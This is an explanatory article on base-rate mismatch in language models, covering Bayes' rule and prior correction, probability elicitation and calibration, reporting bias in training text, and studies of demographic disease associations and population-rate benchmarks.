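# Base-rate mismatch in general-purpose language models

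## Base rates, Bayes' rule and the prior inside a language model

A base rate is the share of cases in a population that belong to some class, before considering anything about the individual case. If 10 card payments in every 1,000 are fraudulent, the base rate of fraud among those payments is 1%. In medicine, the term is prevalence. The base rate of a class depends on the population. For example, pneumonia has one base rate among coughing patients in a hospital ward and another among coughing customers at a pharmacy.

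A general-purpose language model learns from a very broad body of text, and people then use it in settings its developers never studied. Its answers depend on a prior, which is an estimate of how common something is. Base-rate mismatch is the difference between that prior and the base rate in the setting where people use the model. A mismatch can make an answer wrong even when the model interprets the details of the case correctly, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

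### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a reasoner gives a class before seeing the evidence of the case. The posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the class is present than if it is absent. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement, so that 30% becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In the notation of Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the rule is O = Q·R:

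posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90/5 = 18. A reasoner with a 30% prior for fraud starts with odds of 30/70. Multiplying by 18 gives posterior odds of 7.71, or a probability of 88.5%. If the base rate of fraud is really 1%, the prior odds should have been 1/99, which gives posterior odds of 0.18, or a probability of 15.4%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and 90 of these show the sign, while 9,900 are honest and 495 of these show it. Only 90 of the 585 payments with the sign, or 15.4%, are fraudulent.

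The two reasoners' posterior odds differ by the same factor as their prior odds, here about 42, however strong the evidence is, because both multiply their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. With only two classes, a wrong prior therefore does not change how payments rank by suspicion. It does make the probabilities wrong, so decisions that depend on a threshold, such as blocking every payment above 50%, become unreliable.

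### Label shift and the correction formula

Statisticians call this label shift, a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class stay the same. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the example of a disease model trained on one hospital's patients and then used in a hospital or region where the same diseases occur at different rates.

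The correction follows from Bayes' rule in its ordinary form, with y for the class and x for the evidence:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

Write this once for the old setting and once for the new one, and divide the second by the first. Label shift leaves P(x | y) unchanged, so it cancels. What remains is the ratio of the new P(y) to the old, times a factor containing only P(x). That last factor is the same for every class and disappears when the results are scaled to add up to one. Hence, for any number of classes:

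new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × (new base rate of y / old prior of y)

In the fraud example, multiplying the old posterior for fraud, 0.885, by its weight, 0.01/0.30, gives 0.0295. For an honest payment, multiplying the old posterior of 0.115 by the weight of 0.99/0.70 gives 0.1623. Fraud's share of the total is 0.0295/0.1918, or 15.4%. This rescaling, called prior correction, gives exactly the same result as starting from the right base rate, without re-examining the payment.

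Reweighting works only if the change is a label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of a class given the input does not. If a bank takes on many younger customers, and a payment with given features is still as likely as before to be fraudulent, the old posteriors are already right and reweighting them would introduce an error. Other changes alter both the probability of a class given the input and the probability of an input given the class. For example, fraudsters may learn to avoid the warning sign. Its likelihood ratio is then no longer 18, and adjusting the base rate will not restore it.

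The probabilities going into the formula must also be reasonably accurate, as Zhang and colleagues insist. Suppose a model with the 30% prior had overweighted the warning sign and returned 99.9% when 88.5% was warranted. Prior correction to a base rate of 1% would then give 95.9% instead of 15.4%, because the formula removes the old prior but leaves the error in weighing the evidence.

One also needs to know the old prior, which is easy to find for a conventional classifier but hard for a language model. The developer of a fraud classifier can usually count the fraudulent payments in its training set, but a language model has no such set for fraud.

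### Why a language model has no single stored prior

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes it, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, repeating this across a vast amount of text. Post-training then adjusts the model further so that it follows instructions and behaves as its developer wants.

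The two stages produce a rule for assigning probabilities to the next token, not a table of how common fraud or pneumonia is. Those probabilities depend on all the text so far, including how the question is phrased. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models predicted numerical values from a few observations. Changing only the wording about the expected structure, with the observations held fixed, shifted the predictions as a different prior would. Correct hints improved the fit, and wrong ones worsened it.

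A model's prior is therefore a summary of its behaviour. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) say in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* that the prior they infer is not "an explicit internal object stored by the LLM". They treat the log odds between two answers as the sum of a prior term shared by all prompts of a kind, an evidence term for the particular prompt, and noise. This is Bayes' rule again, because taking logarithms turns its product into a sum.

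They tested the idea on a task where the evidence term should be zero. Three small models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one Llama 3.2 model from Meta, had to identify how many places a cipher had shifted the letters of a text. The texts were random strings, so all 26 answers were equally plausible. Even so, each model favoured some answers over others, in its own pattern. The larger Gemma model put most of its probability around a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three, while the Llama model spread its probability more widely. So models can lean towards certain answers without any evidence. The experiments did not cover the harder case, in which prompts carry real information that has to be separated from the prior. One way to estimate the prior in that case is to average a model's probabilities over a sample of inputs, which gives the implicit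 prior. This estimate can be wrong because the average also reflects the evidence in the sample. For example, the reasoner with the 30% prior would average about 9% over payments of which 1% are fraudulent.

### Three ways of reading out a probability

Inferring a model's prior requires first getting a probability from the model. Keeling and Street illustrate three ways to do this with the question of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The first is to ask the model how confident it is and take the percentage it states. The second is to ask the question 100 times and count the answers, so that if 95 name Fincher, the estimate is 95%. The third is to ask for "True" or "False" and look up the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

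When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, how often it gives each answer depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software draws an answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 88.5% and "no" the rest at temperature 1, the usual value in training, will answer "yes" about 98% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 74% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, which removes the distortion, though they see no guarantee that the resulting frequencies track anything like a belief. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the random draw, but "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" still split the probability of the same answer, and a question with the same meaning but different wording can produce different numbers.

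Stated percentages are also unreliable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.247. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on over a quarter of those questions when wrong answers were penalized. Stated confidence was also nearly unrelated to the agreement among repeated answers and to signals the researchers read from the models' internal activity, with a pooled correlation of 0.086.

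Token probabilities can change with the prompt even when the answer doesn't, so they are not a fixed reference. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested this with five open models and four question sets, keeping every answer the same and changing only the text before it. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence estimate. Changing the prompt shifted the gap between token probabilities and stated confidence by about as much as the difference the researchers had set out to measure.

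Both studies concern confidence in factual answers, so probabilities of fraud or disease may not be as unstable. *AutoElicit* (2024) examined priors directly and found that the prior GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, stated when asked differed from the one its predictions implied. An estimate of a model's prior therefore holds for a particular prompt and way of reading out the answer, and prior correction has to use the same prompt and readout as the probabilities it corrects.

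### Three errors that look alike

If a model returns 88.5% for the suspicious payment, where 15.4% is right, any of three errors could have produced that number. The model may have used the wrong base rate, starting from a prior of 30% because it wasn't given the local rate. The prompt may have stated the 1% rate and the model given it too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. Or the model may have used the 1% correctly but misjudged the evidence, treating the warning sign as 764 times as probable under fraud instead of 18 times.

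*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about people. With only one prior and one piece of evidence, it is mathematically impossible to tell whether someone misjudged the prior or the evidence. More cases help because a wrong prior multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case, while misjudged evidence usually distorts some cases more than others. If a model overrates all evidence by one constant factor, however, this is indistinguishable from a wrong prior, and prior correction repairs it equally well. An experimenter can detect base-rate neglect by changing the stated rate and checking whether the answers move as far as they should.

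That last design comes from Kahneman and Tversky. They gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group read that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group read the reverse. The odds in the second group should be 5.44 times those in the first, however strong the evidence in a sketch. The average answers were 50% and 55%, which differ in odds by a factor of about 1.2. With no description at all, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. With a description written to give no clue about the person's profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

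Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, argued that people leave out base rates because they consider them irrelevant. In her main problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The odds that the cab was green are (0.15/0.85) × (0.8/0.2), or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 41%. Across three studies with 147 people, the median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. When the same numbers described two motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns, the base rate seemed to describe the suspected motor itself, and the median answer fell to 40%. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), also concludes that people combine base rates with evidence about the specific case when both seem equally relevant.

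Researchers disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, objected that people almost always use base rates to some degree, which depends on the structure of the task and how they represent it. Koehler also objected that few real tasks fit the narrow framework used as the standard of good judgment. The engineer experiment is compatible with the first objection, since its five-point difference was small but statistically significant. Averages may also hide differences between people. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, found neglect across a much wider range of problems than the classic ones, but one group of participants ignored the base rate almost entirely while the other almost fully accounted for it. And as Howe and colleagues note, researchers mostly assume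 that people adopt the stated rate as their prior and seldom measure whether they do. Someone who distrusts the stated rate will seem to neglect base rates even if they don't. The same may be true of a language model given a base rate in its prompt, so tests on models have to allow for it.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out positive. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width as in Kim and Kang, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

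Calibration is always relative to a population. The reasoner with the 30% prior is perfectly calibrated where 30% of payments are fraudulent. Where the rate is 1%, payments it gives an 88.5% probability of fraud are fraudulent only 15.4% of the time, a gap of 73 percentage points. Its ECE there is still only 0.08, because about 94% of payments lack the warning sign and its estimates for those are off by just four points. When a class is rare, a low average error can hide very inaccurate probabilities on the cases people will act on.

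A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing between cases. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that answers 1% for every payment has an ECE of zero but cannot tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a mild version of this on 842 questions, of which their models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the overall share of correct answers, and it was only half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

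## Diseases and demographic groups in training text

A language model learns how common things are mostly from text, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this mismatch reporting bias. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, the word "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Phrases for plane crashes appear about 604,000 times and phrases for motorcycle crashes about 269,000 times, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. This works out to about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the web text covers more than one country and year, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than 2,000 times.

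Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write more about what interests people or matters to them. Red hair is mentioned about two-thirds as often as brown hair, though far fewer people have it. What gets over-reported also varies by genre, for example between encyclopedias, novels and sports pages.

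Text still contains some evidence of real frequencies. The sentence "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and medical articles often state prevalence outright. A model could therefore learn real rates from distorted text if its training rewarded doing so.

### What next-word training rewards

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose 70% of sentences with a certain opening about a disease go on to name a woman, while women make up 50% of the patients. A model that gives "woman" a 70% probability has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that predicts the true share of patients has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty depends only on the text, so training pushes the model towards 70%. The target changes with the context, however, and if sentences that open with "According to national statistics" continue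 with accurate figures, the same training favors accurate figures there.

Language models can also favor probable text over the answer that the evidence in a prompt requires. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to decode messages in a simple cipher. Each message had exactly one correct solution, so the solution's likelihood as English should not have mattered. GPT-4 got 51% right when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. In Bayesian terms, the model acted as if it had a prior over sentences that could outweigh conclusive evidence. McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts and note that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy considerably. They claim only that improbable answers are harder for such models to produce, not impossible.

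A language model can learn from text without reproducing its raw word counts. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that early pretrained models partly made up for reporting bias because they could generalize to common events that people seldom mention. But the models also overestimated very rare events, amplifying the distortion in their training text.

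### Counting diseases near demographic terms

Researchers can measure the distortion in medicine because health agencies publish disease rates for different groups. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They compiled keywords for 18 diseases and for racial and gender groups. In their main analysis, they counted a co-occurrence whenever a demographic keyword appeared within 50 words of a disease keyword.

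Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, while 43% had a gender term. Among the racial terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up 12.1% of the US population. White people accounted for 37.7% of these terms and 57.8% of the population, and Hispanic people for 7.9% and 18.7%. Population shares are an imperfect benchmark because some diseases are more common in some groups. Hansen and colleagues also compared the text with estimates of who has each disease, and found that Black people were overrepresented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B.

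*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus, counting demographic terms in windows of 50 to 250 tokens around mentions of 89 diseases. The researchers found consistent US prevalence figures for only 15 of the diseases. Terms for White people were the most frequent racial terms for 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas Indigenous Americans often had the highest actual rates.

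That contrast exaggerates the problem because it compares a count with a rate, and only the count grows with the size of the group. A corpus that mentioned every US patient exactly once would still contain few Indigenous patients, since Indigenous people are under 1% of the population. Multiplying each group's rate by its share of the population gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this comparison for diabetes, using the counts and rates from Chen and colleagues and the population shares from Hansen and colleagues.

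| Group | Mentions near diabetes terms | Share of mentions | US rate per 10,000 people | Approximate share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 48% | 860 | 50% |
| Black | 73,293 | 27% | 1,310 | 16% |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 9% | 1,320 | 25% |
| Asian | 28,723 | 11% | 1,140 | 7% |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 5% | 2,350 | 2% |

The last column is approximate because the published rates adjust for age. Indigenous people have the fewest mentions and the highest prevalence, yet their share of mentions in The Pile is about three times their share of patients. The large gaps are the excess of Black terms and the shortage of Hispanic terms. Hypertension and asthma follow the same pattern. Black terms make up 29% of mentions for hypertension and 32% for asthma, while Black people make up about 16% of patients for each. Hispanic terms make up 8% and 9% of mentions, while Hispanic people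 make up about 19% and 16% of patients.

Men and women are about equally numerous, so their mention counts can be compared directly with their disease rates. In the Pile, men and women appear near asthma terms almost equally often, 116,811 times for men and 114,053 for women. The real asthma rates are 550 per 10,000 for men and 960 per 10,000 for women.

### Patients invented by GPT-4 and later models

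These counts describe only the training text. To see what a model produces, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 to write short case descriptions of patients with each of 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 invented patients. The share of these patients who belong to a group estimates the probability the model gives that group, given the disease. This method, counting answers to a repeated question, is the second of Keeling and Street's three readouts.

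GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in people of African ancestry, but 966 of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented were Black. Where it specified a gender, 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. For conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer, most of its patients were men. The racial mix of its patients differed significantly from US estimates for all 18 conditions.

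Zack and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which somewhat exaggerates a model's preferences. But they found little difference across temperatures from 0 to 1, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group barely changed the patients it generated, and telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

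Models newer than GPT-4 made similar errors. Docking, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem in writing before answering. They generated 36,000 cases and specified a US population. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini, 16 with R1 and 12 with GPT-4. The median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini, 31 for R1 and 15 for GPT-4.

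The GPT-4 figures come from the original publication, so differences in procedure may account for part of the increase. Still, the newer models show no improvement. In a sample of 20 cases, R1's written reasoning described diseases as "more prevalent in" some group but never gave a percentage. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be describing a typical patient each time instead of a realistic range of patients. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will describe only women, even if it has the correct figure.

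*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found the same contrast in mental health. Four models produced 28,800 simulated questionnaire responses for people from different demographic groups. The individual profiles were convincing and almost never clinically impossible, but together they did not match the epidemiology of any real population. A clinician reading one case at a time would be unlikely to notice the mismatch.

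An exaggerated link between a group and a disease could also distort diagnosis, with different errors for people inside and outside the group. Suppose that half the patients with a rare disease belong to a group that makes up 12% of the population, but a model acts as if 97% of the patients do. Membership of the group should multiply the odds of disease by 0.50/0.12, or about 4.2, but the model multiplies them by 8.1. For everyone else, the correct factor is 0.50/0.88, or 0.57, but the model uses 0.034. It therefore overstates the odds about twofold inside the group and understates them about seventeenfold outside it. Prior correction with one overall base rate multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it cannot repair both errors. Correcting each group separately could, but only with reliable disease rates for each group and an estimate of the model's prior for each. Tests of diagnosis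 are needed to establish whether models that invent stereotyped patients also misjudge real ones in this way.

### Do models copy the counts?

Hansen and colleagues compared their counts with GPT-4's invented patients and found mixed evidence that these errors come from simply copying corpus frequencies. For hypertension, the text had a modest excess of Black terms, while the output had a far larger excess of Black patients. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 wrote too many Hispanic patients even though the text had too few Hispanic terms. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

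Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on The Pile. For each disease, they inserted each group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by the model's average score. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

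The models' rankings were usually closer to The Pile's counts than to real prevalence, but still not very close. Agreement on the top racial group was generally poor. In The Pile, Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all of them. For gender, larger models departed further from the counts than smaller ones did. The match was no better for frequently mentioned diseases than for rarely mentioned ones.

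Tau against real prevalence was close to zero for models of every size. Chen and colleagues take this as a lack of grounding in medical fact, but their test compares two different probabilities. The sample template concerns the probability of a group given the disease, whereas the real-world ranking uses the probability of the disease given the group. By Bayes' rule, these can rank groups in opposite orders when the groups differ in size. The rate of diabetes is nearly three times as high among Indigenous people, but "Diabetes patients are usually white" is closer to the truth than "Diabetes patients are usually Indigenous", so a model that judged such sentences correctly would score badly.

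Some of the results are wrong on either reading. Meta's Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases with prevalence data, but Asian people had the lowest real rate for 11 of these diseases and are a small minority of US patients. In other models, the ranking changed with the language of the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and Black people first for all 89 in French. US disease rates don't depend on the prompt's language, so these rankings probably reflect how likely the models are to produce certain words in certain sentences more than anything they learned about a disease.

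*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tests copying directly. ClinicalBERT is a small model that fills in missing words, trained on notes from a single US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "black male" or "asian female", and measured how the probabilities of words about patients' behaviour changed compared with "white male". The audit does not cover disease rates, but it addresses the same question of where a model's associations come from.

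For four words about cooperation and three racial groups, the model's probabilities and the words' frequencies in patients' notes differed in opposite directions in 7 of 12 word-group pairs. "Refused", for instance, appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in White patients' notes, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model rather than from the data.

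The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Twelve coin tosses would produce seven or more heads 39% of the time. A second set of words gave 7 contradictions out of 8, but several of those comparisons reuse the same corpus figures for Black men and Black women, so the eight tests are not independent. The paper also reports 21 contradictions among 32 significant findings overall, but its result tables list 17 significant findings.

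A more basic problem with the comparison is that Soetan sorted the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, and a note about a Black patient need not contain the word "black". ClinicalBERT learned from the words of the notes, so its predictions could have matched them perfectly and still differed from the database. Soetan acknowledges that the notes may rarely describe race explicitly. The audit does show that a group's word frequencies are a poor guide to the model's predictions, which agrees with the results from The Pile.

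### What co-occurrence counts leave out

A model can reflect its training text and still match the counts poorly, because it is trained to predict what follows a particular passage, and a count of nearby words discards most of that passage. The sentence "Hypertension is more common in Black adults than in White adults" adds one mention to each group's count, so the comparison is lost. A table of national prevalence figures may add no more to the counts than an anecdote of the same length, though a model could learn much more from the table.

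Keywords are also ambiguous. "White" may be part of "white blood cells", and "black" may describe a colour. Chen and colleagues tried software that tells such uses apart but found it too slow for a corpus of this size. Gender terms can be ambiguous too. Hansen and colleagues give the example "He discovered ovarian cancer", where "he" is not the patient.

Reporting bias also affects mentions of race. Writers often leave race out when they assume a person is White, which would reduce the number of White terms without reducing the number of White patients in the text. Hansen and colleagues suggest this partly explains the excess of Black terms. They also suggest that a model may connect a group with a disease through a third idea, such as poverty, even if the two seldom appear together. That might explain the Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, but the researchers cannot test this with their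 counts.

### Post-training and curated data

Post-training can change a model's associations considerably without making them accurate. Using English sentences, Chen and colleagues found that the original Mistral 7B ranked Black people first for 51 of the 89 diseases and White people first for 38. After further training on example conversations, the figures were 2 and 87. Although White people are the largest group of patients for most diseases in the US, the model may have put them first for nearly everything because it acquired a new preference for the word "White". None of the post-training methods in the study brought a model's rankings close to real prevalence. The researchers suspect that the mix of pretraining text matters more, because post-training mostly changed answers in the language of its own examples.

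Training on more medical text did not solve the problem either. A version of Mistral 7B with extra training on biomedical text ranked Black people first for 74 diseases. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) pretrained models on a curated healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and compared them with models trained on general web text. The test measured how readily each model prescribed opioids to different patients, rather than how it estimated disease prevalence. The healthcare models overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for the elderly, a different pattern of bias from that of the models trained on web text.

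Reporting bias is one reason to expect this. Doctors publish case reports largely because the cases are unusual. Choosing medical sources can remove errors and hearsay, but it does not make the number of mentions proportional to the number of patients.

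## What models know about rates in the US population

Asking a model how common something is in a group of people, and comparing its answer with a survey, tests its knowledge of rates more directly than counting words in its training data or having it invent patients. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 169 such tasks, built from ten large US datasets on health, drug use, medical spending, work, education, household finances, political views and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to give the distribution of an outcome for each value of one characteristic, such as diabetes by state. The other 94 concern yes-or-no outcomes and combine two to five characteristics, such as depression by age, sex and income. Every correct answer is a base rate for a narrow population, such as the share of 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana.

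### Two ways of asking

Plečko and colleagues put each question in two forms. In the first, they give the model "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" with the options "A. yes" and "B. no", and look up the probabilities of A and B as the next token. If these are 1% and 3%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the estimate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models often favour a particular letter or position, so they repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the results.

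The second form is "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The 22 options are 0%, 20 bands of five percentage points each, and 100%. The researchers take the option the model gives the highest probability and use the middle of its band, so "0%-5%" counts as 2.5%. They do not reorder the options here, so a preference for certain letters could still affect the result.

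The first form yields an answer probability and the second a stated percentage.

### What a score means

To score a task, the researchers measure how far the model's percentages are from the survey's in each group, then average over the groups in proportion to their size. They compare this distance with that of two guesses that require almost no knowledge. One guess gives every answer the same probability. The other, used for yes-or-no outcomes, is 0% for everyone if the outcome is less common than not, and 100% otherwise. Whichever guess comes closer to the survey defines a score of 0:

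score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of the better guess)

Negative results count as 0. Surveys sample only part of the population, so a model gets 100 if sampling error could explain its distance.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size have true rates of 10% and 30%. Guessing 0% for both misses by 20 points on average, and guessing 50% misses by 30. The smaller miss, 20 points, is set to score 0. Giving the overall rate of 20% for both groups misses by 10 points and scores 50. A model whose odds are three times too high for both groups has the ratio between the groups' odds exactly right, but it answers 25% and 56%, misses by about 21 points on average, and scores 0. Prior correction would divide its odds by three and raise its score to 100.

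A low score can therefore mean that a model has the wrong overall level, the wrong differences between groups, or both. A small error can also produce a low score when an outcome is rare. If 2% of people in every group have used some drug, the guess of 0% is off by only two percentage points, so a model that answers 5% is off by three and scores 0.

### Scores on the benchmark

When models were scored on their answer probabilities, the best average scores were 22 out of 100 on tasks with one characteristic and 17 on tasks with several. When they were scored on the percentages they stated, the best averages were 41 and 33. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and came from the generation of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. Since no task can score below 0, the averages don't show how badly a model did on its worst tasks.

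Plečko and colleagues also tested two proprietary OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the tasks with several characteristics, using stated percentages only. Both did better than the open-weight models. On the same tasks, however, a constant guess at the true overall rate scored 46. The researchers note that if this guess defined the zero point, every model they tested would score close to 0. The guess has the advantage of using the survey's own overall rate, but it ignores every difference between groups. It still did about as well as the models' estimates, which could take age, sex, race, education and income into account.

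Scores were highest for arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations. Agencies publish the exact figures online for three of these four sources, so the models may have learned them from tables. A check for memorization found no relation between a model's score on a question and its uncertainty about the answer. That check tests whether models had seen the questions themselves and is weaker evidence about whether they had read the published rates.

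The researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web for each question in 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. Eight of the tasks concern marijuana use, two concern health insurance and one concerns smoking, so the test covers few topics. The test can also miss partial improvement, because a model that halves its error may still do worse than the better guess and score 0.

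Training on correct data did not help much either. Plečko and colleagues drew 2,500 respondents from each of two health surveys and had a Gemma model write a short story about each person that mentioned all the survey facts. One story describes a 22-year-old who works in a bookshop and has never tried marijuana. They then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on these stories. When asked to state percentages from the drug-use survey, Llama improved on 6 of 10 tasks with one characteristic and Mistral on 3 of 10, but both still scored 0 on all 33 tasks with several characteristics. On the other survey, the models improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

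The stories contained the right frequencies, but the models apparently did not apply what they learned from them to questions about percentages. The researchers deliberately left out summary statistics, which would have taught the models facts to recite, so the experiment does not show that training on tables of rates would fail.

The low scores also don't seem to come mainly from instruction tuning or from training models to be careful about sex and race. Developers often do train models to be careful about these topics, which 118 of the 169 tasks mention, but most models did only slightly better on the remaining tasks. Models that had only been through pretraining did no better than their instruction-tuned versions, and sometimes did worse.

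### Ranking people correctly at the wrong level

A model's probability estimates can be wrong in their overall level or in how they differ between people, and telling the two errors apart takes a separate measure for each. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used both measures on 17 models from 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. Their software, folktexts, turns individual US Census records into questions. In the main task, a model is given ten facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and estimates the probability that the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The prompt also specifies the population, US residents surveyed in 2018, which a conventional classifier would learn about from its training data.

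They measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They measured calibration by ECE. The table shows some of their results, along with those of two conventional statistical models trained on 1.5 million census records.

| Model | AUC, answer probability | ECE, answer probability | AUC, stated percentage | ECE, stated percentage |
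|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained only | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, pretrained only | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | – | – |
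| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.00 | – | – |

Without any labelled examples, most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their probabilities were far worse. In the most extreme case, Gemma 7B ranked people almost as well as Llama 3 70B, but its answer probabilities put nearly everyone above $50,000, when only 37% were. Its ranking is therefore usable, but not with a 50% threshold.

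The language models didn't always rank people well either. They consistently did worse than logistic regression at ranking people by how likely they were to have recently moved.

### Instruction tuning and expressed uncertainty

Most of the miscalibration that Cruz and colleagues found differs from Gemma's. When scores were computed from answer probabilities, models that had only been pretrained gave scores clustered around 50%, overstating the uncertainty. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, led models to understate it by pushing scores towards 0 and 100%. The pretrained Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22, with no change in AUC.

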